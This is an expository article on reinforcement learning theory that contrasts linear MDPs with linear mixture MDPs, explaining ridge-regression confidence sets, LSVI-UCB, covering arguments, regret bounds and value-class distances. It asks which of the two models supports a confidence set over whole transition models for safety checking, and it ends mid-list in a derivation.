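# Linear MDPs and linear mixture MDPs: which one yields a confidence set over whole transition models

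## Two ways to describe unknown dynamics with a few features

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system, such as a robot, a queueing network or a game, that changes at random with probabilities that depend on the actions a person or program chooses. These probabilities are usually unknown, and a large system has far too many states to estimate every probability separately. Linear MDPs and linear mixture MDPs both deal with this by writing all the probabilities in terms of a small number d of features. The two formulas look alike, and some papers use the same name for both, but they differ in which part of the formula the modeller knows in advance. This difference determines whether the modeller can use data to construct a confidence set of complete transition models or only to estimate certain averages.

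### Markov decision processes

At each step, an MDP is in some state s from a set S. The agent, or decision-maker, takes an action a from a set A and collects a reward r(s,a), and the system moves to a next state s'. The transition kernel P(s'|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. For a fixed pair (s,a), these probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, and we can think of them as one row of a very large table. "Markov" means that the row depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

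A robot on a warehouse floor of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has a million states if only its position matters. If it can try to move in four directions, its kernel has four million rows with a million entries each. The row for "north" from some cell might put probability 0.9 on the next cell north and 0.1 on staying put because the wheels slipped.

A policy is a rule for choosing the action in each state, possibly a different rule at each step. With the policy fixed, no decisions remain and the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain. Many papers cut time into episodes of H steps, and the value function V_h(s) is then the expected total reward from state s, counted from step h to the end of the episode, under a given policy. One computes it backwards from the last step:

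V_h(s) = r(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s'), with a = π_h(s) and V_{H+1} = 0.

The sum on the right is the expectation of V_{h+1} at the next state.

In reinforcement learning the agent does not know P. It sees only transitions, triples (s,a,s') that it collects by acting. The tabular approach estimates each row of the kernel separately, which works only when there are few rows. Regret is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. For tabular problems, known lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm over T steps grow like √(H²|S||A|T). To do better, one has to assume that different rows have something in common, so that data from one state-action pair is informative about others. A feature map expresses such an assumption. In its simplest form, it is a known function φ that assigns a vector of d numbers to each state-action pair.

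### The two definitions

A linear MDP is a decision process whose kernel factors as

P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s') = φ_1(s,a)μ_1(s') + … + φ_d(s,a)μ_d(s').

The modeller knows φ but not the d measures μ_1, …, μ_d, each of which assigns a number to every possible next state. This definition comes from *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which also requires the reward to be linear in the same features and lets the measures change from step to step. It allows signed measures, so a single μ_i may take negative values as long as the combination is a proper probability distribution for every (s,a).

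The easiest case to picture has feature vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. We can then read φ_i(s,a) as the probability that taking action a in state s sends the system into hidden mode i, and μ_i as the distribution of the next state given that mode. The modeller knows the probability of each mode for every state and action, but doesn't know the next-state distribution for each mode.

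A linear mixture MDP is a decision process with

P(s'|s,a) = θ_1P_1(s'|s,a) + … + θ_dP_d(s'|s,a),

where the base models P_1, …, P_d are known transition kernels and only the d weights θ_i are unknown. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, give this definition, though they let the base models be signed as well. An equivalent notation collects the base models into one vector φ(s'|s,a) and writes P(s'|s,a) = φ(s'|s,a)·θ. The feature map now takes three arguments, because the next state is one of its inputs.

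The known base models can come from a collection of imperfect simulators, as Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019) propose in *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles*. For the warehouse robot, these might be ten simulators that each assume a different level of wheel slip. Ayoub and colleagues give the example of a queueing network with unknown arrival and service rates. Over a short enough time step, the transition probabilities become nearly linear in those rates, so the rates themselves can serve as θ.

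Using the same weights everywhere is restrictive, since a simulator may be accurate on smooth floor and poor on ramps. Modi and colleagues therefore let the weights depend on the state and action through known features. The model is still a linear mixture, but it has more weights. With five simulators and four regions of the floor, each pairing of a simulator with a region becomes a separate base term that is active only in that region, which gives 20 terms and 20 unknown weights.

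The research behind both definitions aimed to learn a high-reward policy with a guarantee that does not depend on the number of states, and both definitions make this possible. Up to logarithmic factors, Jin and colleagues prove a regret bound of √(d³H³T) for linear MDPs, and Ayoub and colleagues prove d√(H³T) for linear mixtures. Neither expression contains |S| or |A|, so the two assumptions look about equally useful to someone who only wants a good policy.

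### Counting the unknowns

The two models differ in how much of the kernel remains unknown. Any tabular MDP fits both definitions if d is large enough, so the tabular case is a good place to start.

A tabular MDP is a linear MDP with d = |S||A| features, one for each state-action pair. The vector φ(s,a) has a 1 in the position belonging to (s,a) and zeros elsewhere, and the measure in that position is the row P(·|s,a) of the transition matrix.

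A tabular MDP can be written as a linear mixture MDP with one feature for each triple (s,a,s'). In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping*, Zhou, He and Gu (2020) let φ(s'|s,a) be the vector with a 1 in the triple's position and 0 elsewhere, and let θ be the list of all the transition probabilities, so d = |S|²|A|. The individual features are not valid transition models, since each one puts a 1 in one cell of the transition table and leaves every other row empty, but their sum weighted by θ still gives the correct probabilities.

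So d is |S| times larger in the mixture form for the same process. With two states and two actions, the linear MDP has d = 4 and the mixture has d = 8. Both still have eight unknown numbers, because each of the linear MDP's four unknown measures has two entries. The two values of d are not directly comparable, because d counts measures in the linear MDP and single numbers in the mixture.

If both models have d = 10 and a million states, the linear MDP has ten unknown measures with a million entries each, or ten million unknown numbers. Requiring every row to sum to one removes about ten of them. The linear mixture MDP has ten unknown weights, or nine if the base models are proper kernels, because the weights must then sum to one. With infinitely many states, the number of unknown weights in the mixture stays the same, while the linear MDP has what Jin and colleagues call "infinite degrees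 of freedom".

In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) study objectives that depend on how often a policy visits each state, for which they need to estimate the transition model itself. They point out that in a linear MDP every next state has its own unknown vector of d coefficients, so a direct estimate takes memory proportional to the number of states. To save memory, they keep coefficients only for next states that appear in the data and set the rest to zero. This adds no information about the unseen states.

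The mixture has few unknowns because its base models must be specified in full. Ten base models of the warehouse robot contain 40 trillion transition probabilities, and the modeller must supply them all accurately enough that some weighting of the models reproduces the real robot. The linear MDP requires only 40 million numbers, ten for each of the four million state-action pairs. If the modeller does not know φ, the same factored formula defines a low-rank MDP, which *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (2023) describes as strictly harder to learn than a linear MDP.

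### Neither class contains the other

Tabular processes fit both forms, but neither class is a special case of the other. Zhou and colleagues show this with an example of a linear MDP that is not a linear mixture MDP, and an example of the reverse.

Their first example is a linear MDP of the hidden-mode kind, with positive features that sum to one and unknown measures μ_i. It does not fit the mixture form because no finite list of base models can cover all the kernels that arise as the μ_i range over all possible measures on an infinite state space. Any single kernel P is trivially a mixture, with P itself as the only base model and θ = 1, but writing down that mixture requires already knowing P.

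The second example is a linear mixture MDP but not a linear MDP for any finite number of features. States are real numbers and actions are non-zero real numbers. The transition model is a weighted sum of base models P_i, each of which draws the next state from a Gaussian centred at s + i with standard deviation |a|, so the state drifts by roughly i and the action controls the noise. In a linear MDP with d features, every row is a combination of the same d measures, so any d + 1 rows are linearly dependent. But when a = 1 and the states are far apart, each row is a weighted sum of Gaussians of equal width, and no two rows share a centre. Gaussians of equal width with different centres are linearly independent, so there are arbitrarily many independent rows.

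The same problem arises in the warehouse example, where the state space is finite. If the robot never slipped, each cell would be reached with certainty by some move, so the kernel would contain a million linearly independent rows and a linear MDP would need a million features. Linear MDPs tend to fit systems badly when the next state is close to the current one, but linear mixture MDPs can fit them well because each base model can include the local motion.

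On a finite state space, either form can always be converted to the other by multiplying the number of features by |S|. To turn a linear MDP into a mixture, define a base term for each feature i and each possible next state x that equals φ_i(s,a) when s' = x and zero otherwise. Its weight is the unknown number μ_i(x). With ten features and a million states, the mixture has ten million weights, the same count as before. To go the other way, use all the numbers P_i(x|s,a) as features. With ten base models, this gives a linear MDP with ten million features, though it treats as unknown much that the modeller knew. The two classes are therefore the same on finite problems if d is unrestricted, and the claim that neither contains the other applies only when d must be small.

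Modi and colleagues describe the linear MDP assumption as a special case of their own ensemble setting, with base models that ignore s and a. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' statement, despite the apparent disagreement, because Modi and colleagues are comparing the shapes of the formulas. They acknowledge that some algorithms for linear MDPs work without knowing the base distributions. In their own setting, even one unknown base model turns the problem into learning an arbitrary MDP, and the number of samples needed grows with |S||A|. Unknown measures are less of a problem in a linear MDP because all state-action pairs share the same d measures, so every transition gives information about all of them.

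### Names

The literature uses these names inconsistently. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization*, define a "linear MDP" as a process with P(s'|s,a) = ψ(s,a,s')·θ, which is the mixture form. Three of the four also worked on the paper by Jin and colleagues, where "linear MDP" has the other meaning, and they note that neither definition implies the other. Zhou and colleagues call the mixture form a "linear kernel MDP", but *Optimistic MLE* (2022) uses that name for the bilinear MDP, P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·Mψ(s'), which has two known feature maps and an unknown matrix M. The bilinear MDP is a special case of both classes. Recent work is more consistent, and both *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) and *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) use the term linear mixture MDP.

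The safest way to tell which model a paper uses is to look at the known feature map rather than the model's name. If the map takes s, a and s' as inputs and the unknown is a single vector, the model is a linear mixture MDP. If the map takes only s and a, and the unknown is a function of s', it is a linear MDP in the sense used here.

### Confidence sets

Finite data never determine the unknowns exactly, so a useful estimate comes with a statement of how far off it might be. A confidence set is computed from the data and contains the true parameter with at least a stated probability, say 95%. The true parameter is fixed and the set varies with the data, so if one repeated the experiment many times, at least 95% of the resulting sets would contain it. In a model-level confidence set, each member is a complete transition kernel, and the set contains the true kernel with at least the stated probability.

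Most of the sets in this literature have the same shape. Suppose that each observation t consists of a known vector x_t in d dimensions and a number y_t = x_t·θ* + noise, where θ* is the unknown parameter. After n observations the confidence set is the ellipsoid

{θ : ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ β}.

Here θ is a candidate parameter. The matrix Σ = λI + x_1x_1ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ records which directions the data have covered, where I is the identity matrix and λ > 0 is a small constant that keeps Σ invertible. The centre θ̂ = Σ⁻¹(x_1y_1 + … + x_ny_n) is the ridge-regression estimate, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large parameters. The weighted norm is ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv), and β is the radius. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, show that one may take

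β = R√(2 log(√(det Σ / det λI) / δ)) + √λ·B,

where R bounds the size of the noise (in the sense that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R), B is a known bound on the length of θ*, and δ is the allowed probability of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ* at every n simultaneously.

The result also holds when the choice of x_t depends on earlier observations, as it always does in reinforcement learning, because the agent uses what it has learned to choose its next action. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that several earlier papers overlooked this dependence and made errors as a result.

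The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with many observations and wide in directions with few. Suppose d = 2 and λ = 1, with 100 observations whose vectors are unit vectors along the first axis and 4 whose vectors are unit vectors along the second. Then Σ is diagonal with entries 101 and 5, and the ellipsoid extends β/√101 ≈ 0.10β from its centre in the first direction and β/√5 ≈ 0.45β in the second. A small set therefore requires data in every direction that matters, which a large total number of observations does not guarantee.

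### Distance between kernels

Judging whether a confidence set is small enough also requires a measure of how different two kernels are. The strictest measure in common use is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For distributions p and q on a finite set, it equals half the sum of |p(s') − q(s')| over all s'. If p gives three states the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and q gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the distance is 0.1. The distance between two kernels is usually the largest distance between corresponding rows. Jin and colleagues use total variation to measure how far a real process departs from the linear form. Modi and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences without halving it for the same purpose, so their distances between transition probabilities are twice as large.

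Total variation is useful for safety because it bounds the difference in probability for every event at once. If two kernels for the warehouse robot are within 0.01 of each other in every row, the robot's probability of landing in a forbidden cell at the next step differs by at most 0.01 between them. This holds for any choice of forbidden cells, even one made after seeing the data. However, total variation does not account for how close the cells are to each other. If one model sends the robot to cell 500 with certainty and another sends it to cell 501 with certainty, the distance between the models is 1, the maximum, even if the two cells are interchangeable in practice.

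### What a checker needs to know

A checker, or verifier, is a procedure that takes a model, a policy and a safety requirement and determines whether the policy meets the requirement in that model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases an approach to AI safety on such checks. Under its definition, the world model must cover all effects of the system that are relevant to the safety specification, so the detail required depends on the specification.

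In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey that connects AI with formal verification, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain that computing the value of a fixed policy is the same task as model checking the Markov chain it induces, and that the usual methods assume precisely known transition probabilities. When the probabilities come from data, the robust alternative is to give the checker a set of possible kernels and compute the worst case over that set. A confidence set over whole transition models would be a natural choice.

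It is less clear that the checker always needs so much. Consider the failure probability, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps. Write u_h(s) for this probability when the system is in state s with h steps left. It equals 1 if s is unsafe, and for a safe state u_0(s) = 0 and

u_h(s) = Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) u_{h−1}(s'), where a is the policy's action.

This has the same form as the equation for the value function. The kernel enters only through the expectation of one function, u_{h−1}, at the next state, so two kernels that agree on those expectations give the same failure probability even if they differ elsewhere. But after the first step of the recursion, u_{h−1} depends on the unknown kernel, and it changes whenever the policy or the unsafe region changes. Does a checker need the whole kernel, or only the expectations of certain functions? If only the expectations, can those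 functions be identified before the data come in?

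## Linear MDPs: why data fix expectations but not the next-state distribution

In a linear MDP, the expectation of any one function at the next state depends on only d unknown numbers, however many states there are. For a function V of the state,

Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V(s') = Σ_{s'} φ(s,a)·μ(s')V(s') = φ(s,a)·w_V, where w_V = Σ_{s'} μ(s')V(s').

The features φ(s,a) do not depend on s', so they come out of the sum, leaving a vector w_V of d numbers that is the same for every state and action. In the hidden-mode case, entry i of w_V is the average of V over the next states that mode i produces. If V equals 1 inside a forbidden zone of the warehouse and 0 outside it, entry i is the probability that mode i puts the robot in the zone.

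The reward in a linear MDP is also linear in φ, so for every policy, the expected total reward after taking action a in state s is linear in φ(s,a), with d weights. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation under Adaptivity Constraints* (Wang, Zhou and Gu, 2021) describes estimating these weights as the core idea behind almost all algorithms for linear MDPs. But each new function V has its own w_V, which adds d unknowns.

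### Ridge regression for the measures

Suppose the data are n transitions (s_i, a_i, s'_i), and write φ_i for φ(s_i,a_i). Pick one possible next state x, and let y_i be 1 if s'_i = x and 0 otherwise. The expected value of y_i is P(x|s_i,a_i) = φ_i·μ(x), so this is a linear regression problem in which the unknown vector is μ(x). The ridge estimate is

μ̂(x) = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i y_i, with Λ = λI + Σ_i φ_iφ_iᵀ.

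Λ is the same coverage matrix as in the general regression problem, and it does not depend on x. We can therefore write the estimates for all next states in one line:

μ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i δ(s'_i),

where δ(s'_i) is the distribution that puts probability 1 on the observed next state s'_i. If x never appears as a next state, every y_i is zero and so is μ̂(x).

To estimate the expectation of V, multiply μ̂(x) by V(x) and add up over x:

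ŵ_V = Σ_x μ̂(x)V(x) = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i V(s'_i).

The right-hand side is the result of a ridge regression of the values V(s'_i) on the features φ_i. So estimating the measures and then taking an expectation gives the same answer as regressing V(s') on φ directly. The regression uses V only at the n next states in the data.

Suppose there are two hidden modes and λ = 1. The robot lands in the forbidden zone in 30 of 100 transitions with φ = (1, 0) and in 1 of 4 transitions with φ = (0, 1). Then ŵ_V = (30/101, 1/5), or about (0.30, 0.20). For a state-action pair with φ = (0.5, 0.5), the estimated probability of entering the zone is about 0.25, even if the robot has never tried that action in that state.

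The corresponding estimate of a whole row of the kernel is P̂(·|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ̂(·), which reweights the observed next states. The weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so P̂ is generally not a transition kernel, though it can still give accurate expectations.

### The error for a function fixed in advance

Each observation V(s'_i) equals its expectation φ_i·w_V plus noise η_i. Substituting this into the formula for ŵ_V gives the error at any state-action pair, with φ short for φ(s,a):

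φ·(ŵ_V − w_V) = φᵀΛ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_iη_i − λφᵀΛ⁻¹w_V.

The last term is the bias from the ridge penalty, and it is small when λ is small or the data are plentiful. The noise in the other term has mean zero given the past if V does not depend on the data. The confidence ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues then applies directly, with V(s'_i) as the observation and w_V as the unknown parameter.

Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, state the resulting bound for a fixed function with values between −H and H. With probability at least 1 − δ,

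‖ŵ_V − w_V‖_Λ ≤ β, with β = H√(d log((1 + nR²/λ)/δ)) + CH√(λd),

where R bounds the length of the feature vectors and C the size of the measures. They give each action its own measures and let the features depend only on the state, but the argument is the same. The radius β is of order H√d up to logarithms. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the expected next value is at most β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ⁻¹} at every state-action pair.

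Jin and colleagues interpret m = 1/‖φ‖²_{Λ⁻¹} as the effective number of observations in the direction φ, so the second factor is 1/√m and the error bound is β/√m. In the example above, m is 101 for φ = (1, 0) and 5 for φ = (0, 1). For the untried pair with φ = (0.5, 0.5), it is about 19. The poorly observed mode limits accuracy there, although half the weight is on the well-observed one.

This is enough to estimate, for example, the probability of entering a zone on the map at the next step, if we choose the zone before collecting data, but planning over many steps needs more.

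### LSVI-UCB

The standard algorithm for linear MDPs is least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds, or LSVI-UCB, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses it to explain the subject. It estimates Q_h(s,a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s at step h and then acting as well as possible. Before each episode, it sets Q_{H+1} = 0 and works backwards from step H to step 1:

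1. Compute Λ_h from the features of all state-action pairs that the agent visited at step h in earlier episodes.
2. Give each of those visits the target y_i = r_i + max_a Q_{h+1}(s'_i,a), which is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
3. Regress the targets on the features to get w_h = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i y_i.
4. Set Q_h(s,a) = min{φ(s,a)·w_h + β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}, H}.

The agent then plays the episode, always choosing the action with the highest Q_h in its current state.

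The second term in step 4 is a bonus equal to the regression's error bound. With high probability, this bonus makes Q_h at least as large as the true optimal value everywhere. The agent therefore tries actions it has little data on. Even if such an action turns out to be poor, trying it adds to Λ_h and shrinks the bonus for similar actions.

None of the steps uses the transition kernel. Step 2 evaluates Q_{h+1} only at next states that appear in the data, and memory and running time do not depend on |S|. Jin and colleagues say that the algorithm "bypasses the need for fully learning the transition model". Their proof works even if the kernel is not linear in φ, as long as the expectations of the value functions that the algorithm can produce are.

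### When the function depends on the data

The bound for a fixed function does not cover step 2. At step h, the algorithm needs the expectation of V_{h+1}(s') = max_a Q_{h+1}(s',a), which is itself estimated from the same data. This is true even if each step has a separate kernel, because the next state at step h is also the state from which the agent acts at step h + 1. So the same observation enters both regressions, and the noise no longer has to average to zero.

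As an extreme case, suppose that d = 1 and φ = 1 everywhere, so the next state always has the same distribution. Let that distribution be uniform over the million cells of the warehouse. After 1,000 transitions, define V to be 1 on the cells the robot has reached and 0 elsewhere. With λ = 1, the estimated expectation of V is 1000/1001, or about 0.999, but the true expectation is at most 0.001. If V instead marked a zone fixed before the robot collected the data, the typical error would be below 0.02.

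LSVI-UCB cannot produce a function that singles out the observed cells in this way. Its value functions all have the form

V(s) = min{max_a [φ(s,a)·w + β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ⁻¹}], H},

so a vector w, a matrix Λ and a number β determine each one completely. Jin and colleagues use this in a covering argument. They choose a finite list of N functions such that every function of this form is within ε of some function on the list, at every state. They then apply the fixed-function bound to each function on the list with error probability δ/N. With probability at least 1 − δ all N bounds hold together, and so every function that the algorithm might produce has a bound too, apart from a small correction for ε.

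This changes the squared radius from roughly H²(d + log(1/δ)) to H²(d + log N + log(1/δ)), leaving out constants and other logarithms. If L bounds the length of w and B bounds β, the list can be short enough that

log N ≤ d log(1 + 4L/ε) + d² log(1 + 8√d·B²/(λε²)).

The d² term comes from the d² entries of the matrix Λ. It is larger than the other terms, so β rises from order H√d to order Hd. Without the bonus, w would be the only parameter, log N would be of order d, and β would stay at order H√d, so the extra factor of √d comes from including the uncertainty estimate in the value function.

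With d = 10, H = 20 and 100,000 episodes, the bound on log N is about 3,100 if the unspecified constant in β is set to 1. The bound would be the same for a warehouse with a billion cells. *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the same kind of argument for models in which a similarity function replaces the finite list of features. In that setting, one can instead assume that the value functions belong to a suitably restricted class.

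The regret bound follows from β. Because the estimates are optimistic, the regret in an episode is at most the sum of 2β‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} over the pairs the agent visits, plus noise that largely cancels out. For any one step h, the squared norms ‖φ‖²_{Λ⁻¹} add up to at most about 2d times a logarithm over all K episodes, because each visit in a poorly covered direction improves the coverage there. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the norms themselves add up to order √(dK). Multiplying by the H steps and by β = dH gives √(d³H⁴K), which is the 2019 bound √(d³H³T), since the total number of steps is T = KH.

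### Every event at once

Enough expectations can determine a kernel. Jin and colleagues use this fact in a proof that compares two policies differing only in one state x. With the same linear function for both policies, the two expected next values differ by P(x|s,a) times a known constant. Repeating this for every x would recover the whole row P(·|s,a). It remains to check whether an error bound that covers so many functions at once would still be useful.

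A bound in total variation has to hold for every event, meaning every set of next states. An event's probability is the expectation of the function that equals 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere. With |S| states there are 2^|S| such functions, so log N is |S| log 2. The radius in the covering argument then grows like √(d + |S|), which is essentially √|S| for a large state space. Neu and Pike-Burke give this as the reason total variation can lead to "trivially large confidence sets" in a linear MDP.

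To see the size of the effect, suppose that ten hidden modes govern a warehouse of a million cells, every state-action pair belongs entirely to one mode, and the data contain 10,000 transitions from each mode. For N functions with values between 0 and 1, the ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gives a radius of

β = ½√(d log(1 + n/λ) + 2 log(N/δ)) + √(λd).

With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are as follows.

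| What must be accurate | log N | β | Error bound at any pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One event fixed in advance | 0 | 8.7 | 0.087 |
| The probability of each single cell | 13.8 | 9.3 | 0.093 |
| Every event (total variation) | 693,147 | 592 | 5.9 |

An error bound of 5.9 is useless, because no two probabilities differ by more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 35 million transitions from each mode, or 350 million in all.

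Covering each cell separately requires almost nothing extra, because it adds a million functions to the list rather than 2 to the power of a million. Small errors in single cells can still add up to a large error for a zone with many cells. Some objectives depend only on the figures for single states, though. Lin and colleagues assume that each component of their objective's gradient depends on how often the policy visits a single state-action pair. Under this and other assumptions, their sample complexity for linear MDPs does not depend on the number of states.

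The covering argument only bounds the error from above, so a better estimator might still avoid the dependence on |S|. A variation on the one-feature example rules this out. Suppose the next state is uniform over half of the million cells, with every choice of half equally likely beforehand. After 1,000 transitions, the data identify at most 1,000 cells in that half. Each of the other 999,000 or more cells still has about an even chance of having probability 0 or 2 in a million, so any estimate of its probability will be off by at least about one in a million on average. The total variation distance is half the sum of these errors, or at least about 0.5 on average. Jin and colleagues conclude that with infinitely many states, no algorithm can establish closeness in total variation from a finite number of samples.

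In *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?*, Cui and Yang (2020) estimate a kernel from a simulator that can generate next states for any chosen state-action pair, then compute the best policy for the estimated kernel. With K features (K is their name for d), estimating the kernel accurately in total variation takes a number of samples proportional to K|S|, the number of unknown parameters. Finding a policy within ε of optimal takes only about K/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the discount factor. They prove the policy bound under the anchor condition, which requires every feature vector to be a convex combination of those of a few sampled state-action pairs.

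The value functions in their proof also depend on the data, but the proof uses a much smaller cover than the one for LSVI-UCB. The estimated row for a sampled pair may have a million entries, but it affects the value function only through a single number, the expected next value that it implies. Replacing the estimated row with the true one and adjusting the reward by a suitable amount u gives exactly the same value function. So the possible value functions form a family with one parameter, u, and the family doesn't depend on the data for that row. A grid of values of u covers them all. This is why an estimated kernel that is far from the truth in total variation can still lead to a nearly optimal policy.

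### Regret bounds since 2019

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced LSVI-UCB++, whose regret is of order d√(H³K) when the number of episodes K is large. This improves on the 2019 bound for LSVI-UCB by a factor of √(dH), which is about 14 for d = 10 and H = 20. The new bound matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

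The new algorithm still regresses values on features. It saves a factor of √H by weighting each observation by the inverse of its estimated variance, so transitions with very unpredictable next values count for less. A value function bounded by H can have a variance of up to H² at a single step, but the variances summed over the H steps of an episode are also only of order H², which the weighting exploits.

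The saving of √d comes from going back to a fixed function, the true optimal value function. It is unknown but does not depend on the data, so it needs no cover. He and colleagues estimate its variance directly and treat the difference between it and the algorithm's current estimate separately. They also recompute the value functions only when the determinant of at least one coverage matrix has doubled. Fewer updates mean fewer parameters, which keeps the class of possible value functions small. Wang and colleagues had already shown that LSVI-UCB keeps its original regret bound with about dH log T policy updates instead of one per episode.

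He and colleagues also found an error in an earlier proof of the same rate, in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), and report that its authors have since fixed it with the same rule for infrequent updates. The theorem in that paper reaches the optimal rate only when T is at least the larger of H⁴d¹⁰ and H⁵d⁶, which is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ steps for d = 10 and H = 20.

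LSVI-UCB++ is still the standard algorithm for comparison in 2026. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) analyses it for problems where every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least Δ > 0. Its expected regret is at most of order d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵, up to logarithmic factors, so it grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes K. The paper shows that a broad class of algorithms that keep this kind of exploration bonus throughout learning cannot avoid the factor d² in the leading term. Its lower bound for arbitrary algorithms is dH³ log K/Δ, which is smaller than the leading term of the upper bound by a factor of d, up to logarithmic factors.

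### Long horizons

All the bounds so far grow with the episode length H, partly because longer episodes allow larger total rewards. Earlier work on tabular MDPs and linear mixture MDPs had shown that longer episodes make learning only slightly harder when the total reward per episode is at most 1. In those settings an algorithm can estimate the transition kernel and compute the value functions from it. If the kernel is the same at every step, the number of unknowns does not depend on H.

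Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* that this approach does not work for linear MDPs, where the number of unknowns grows with |S|. They consider it "impossible to recover the transition model" and call learning a linear MDP "fundamentally harder" than learning a linear mixture MDP.

Working with value functions makes it difficult to share data between steps. Even with a single kernel, the value function changes from step to step because less time is left to collect rewards. So up to H different regression problems use the same transitions, and an observation that is very noisy for one value function may be quite precise for another. One solution is to run a separate weighted regression for each value function. The total change in the value functions over an episode also has a provable limit that depends on d and not on H.

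The regret is of order d^5.5√K + d^6.5, with only logarithmic dependence on H. This is the first such bound for linear MDPs, but the high powers of d make it mainly a theoretical result. With rewards scaled comparably, the best horizon-dependent bounds are of order d√(HK). The leading term of the new bound is smaller only when H exceeds d⁹, which is a billion steps for d = 10. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

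Before each episode, the algorithm chooses the most favourable transition kernel from a set of candidates. A kernel belongs to the set if, for every function in a finite cover of the possible value functions, the expected next value it gives is close to the regression estimate. The data do not restrict the candidates in any other way, so two of them can agree on all of these expectations and still assign very different probabilities to the same set of next states.

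## What kind of model set a linear MDP does allow

Linear MDPs support sets of models as well as value estimates. The candidate kernels in the horizon-free algorithm form such a set, even though Zhang and colleagues consider the true model impossible to recover. Neu and Pike-Burke constructed two such sets in 2020, when every optimistic algorithm they knew of for linear MDPs added bonuses to estimated values. They define a set of plausible kernels and let a planner choose the most favourable one. One of their sets recovers LSVI-UCB, and the other leads to ELEANOR, which has a better regret bound but is much harder to run.

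### The value-class distance

A set of models needs a centre and a distance. The natural centre is the ridge estimate P̂(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ̂(s'). Total variation is a poor choice of distance, because the radius would have to grow like √|S|. Neu and Pike-Burke replace it with the value-class distance

D(P̃, P̂)(s,a) = max_{V∈𝒱} |Σ_{s'} (P̃(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)) V(s')|,

where 𝒱 is the class of all value functions that the algorithm could produce for the next step. Their formula has no absolute value, but their proof bounds the error in both directions.

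If 𝒱 contained every function with values between 0 and 1, the value-class distance between two probability distributions would equal their total variation distance. A smaller class can give a smaller distance. For example, the distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) over three states are 0.1 apart in total variation, but their value-class distance is zero if every function in 𝒱 has the same value at the first and third states.

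### The local set

The first set has one constraint for each state-action pair. It contains every kernel P̃ with

D(P̃, P̂)(s,a) ≤ ε(s,a) = β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ⁻¹} for all s and a,

where β is of order Hd, up to logarithms. The covering argument for LSVI-UCB shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true kernel satisfies all these constraints in every episode.

The constraints apply to each row separately, so a kernel in the local set can combine any permitted row for one state-action pair with any permitted row for another, even if no single choice of the measures μ produces both. The set therefore includes many kernels that are not linear MDPs, although its centre comes from a linear estimate.

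An optimistic planner has to find the policy and the member of the set that together give the highest expected reward. A direct search would be hopeless with a million entries in each row. Neu and Pike-Burke show that the search is equivalent to dynamic programming with a bonus:

1. Describe a policy by its occupancy measure q_h(s,a), the probability that the system is in state s and the policy takes action a at step h. The expected total reward is the sum of q_h(s,a)r(s,a), which is linear in q. The kernel enters through flow constraints: the probability of being in s' at step h + 1 must equal Σ_{s,a} q_h(s,a)P̃(s'|s,a).
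2. The planner chooses both q and P̃, and the flow constraints multiply them, so the problem is not convex. Replace P̃ with J_h(s,a,s') = q_h(s,a)P̃(s'|s,a), the probability of the whole transition. The flow constraints are now linear, and the distance constraint becomes D(J, qP̂) ≤ εq, which is convex.
3. For this convex problem, the maximum equals the minimum of a dual problem with one variable V_h(s) for each flow constraint.
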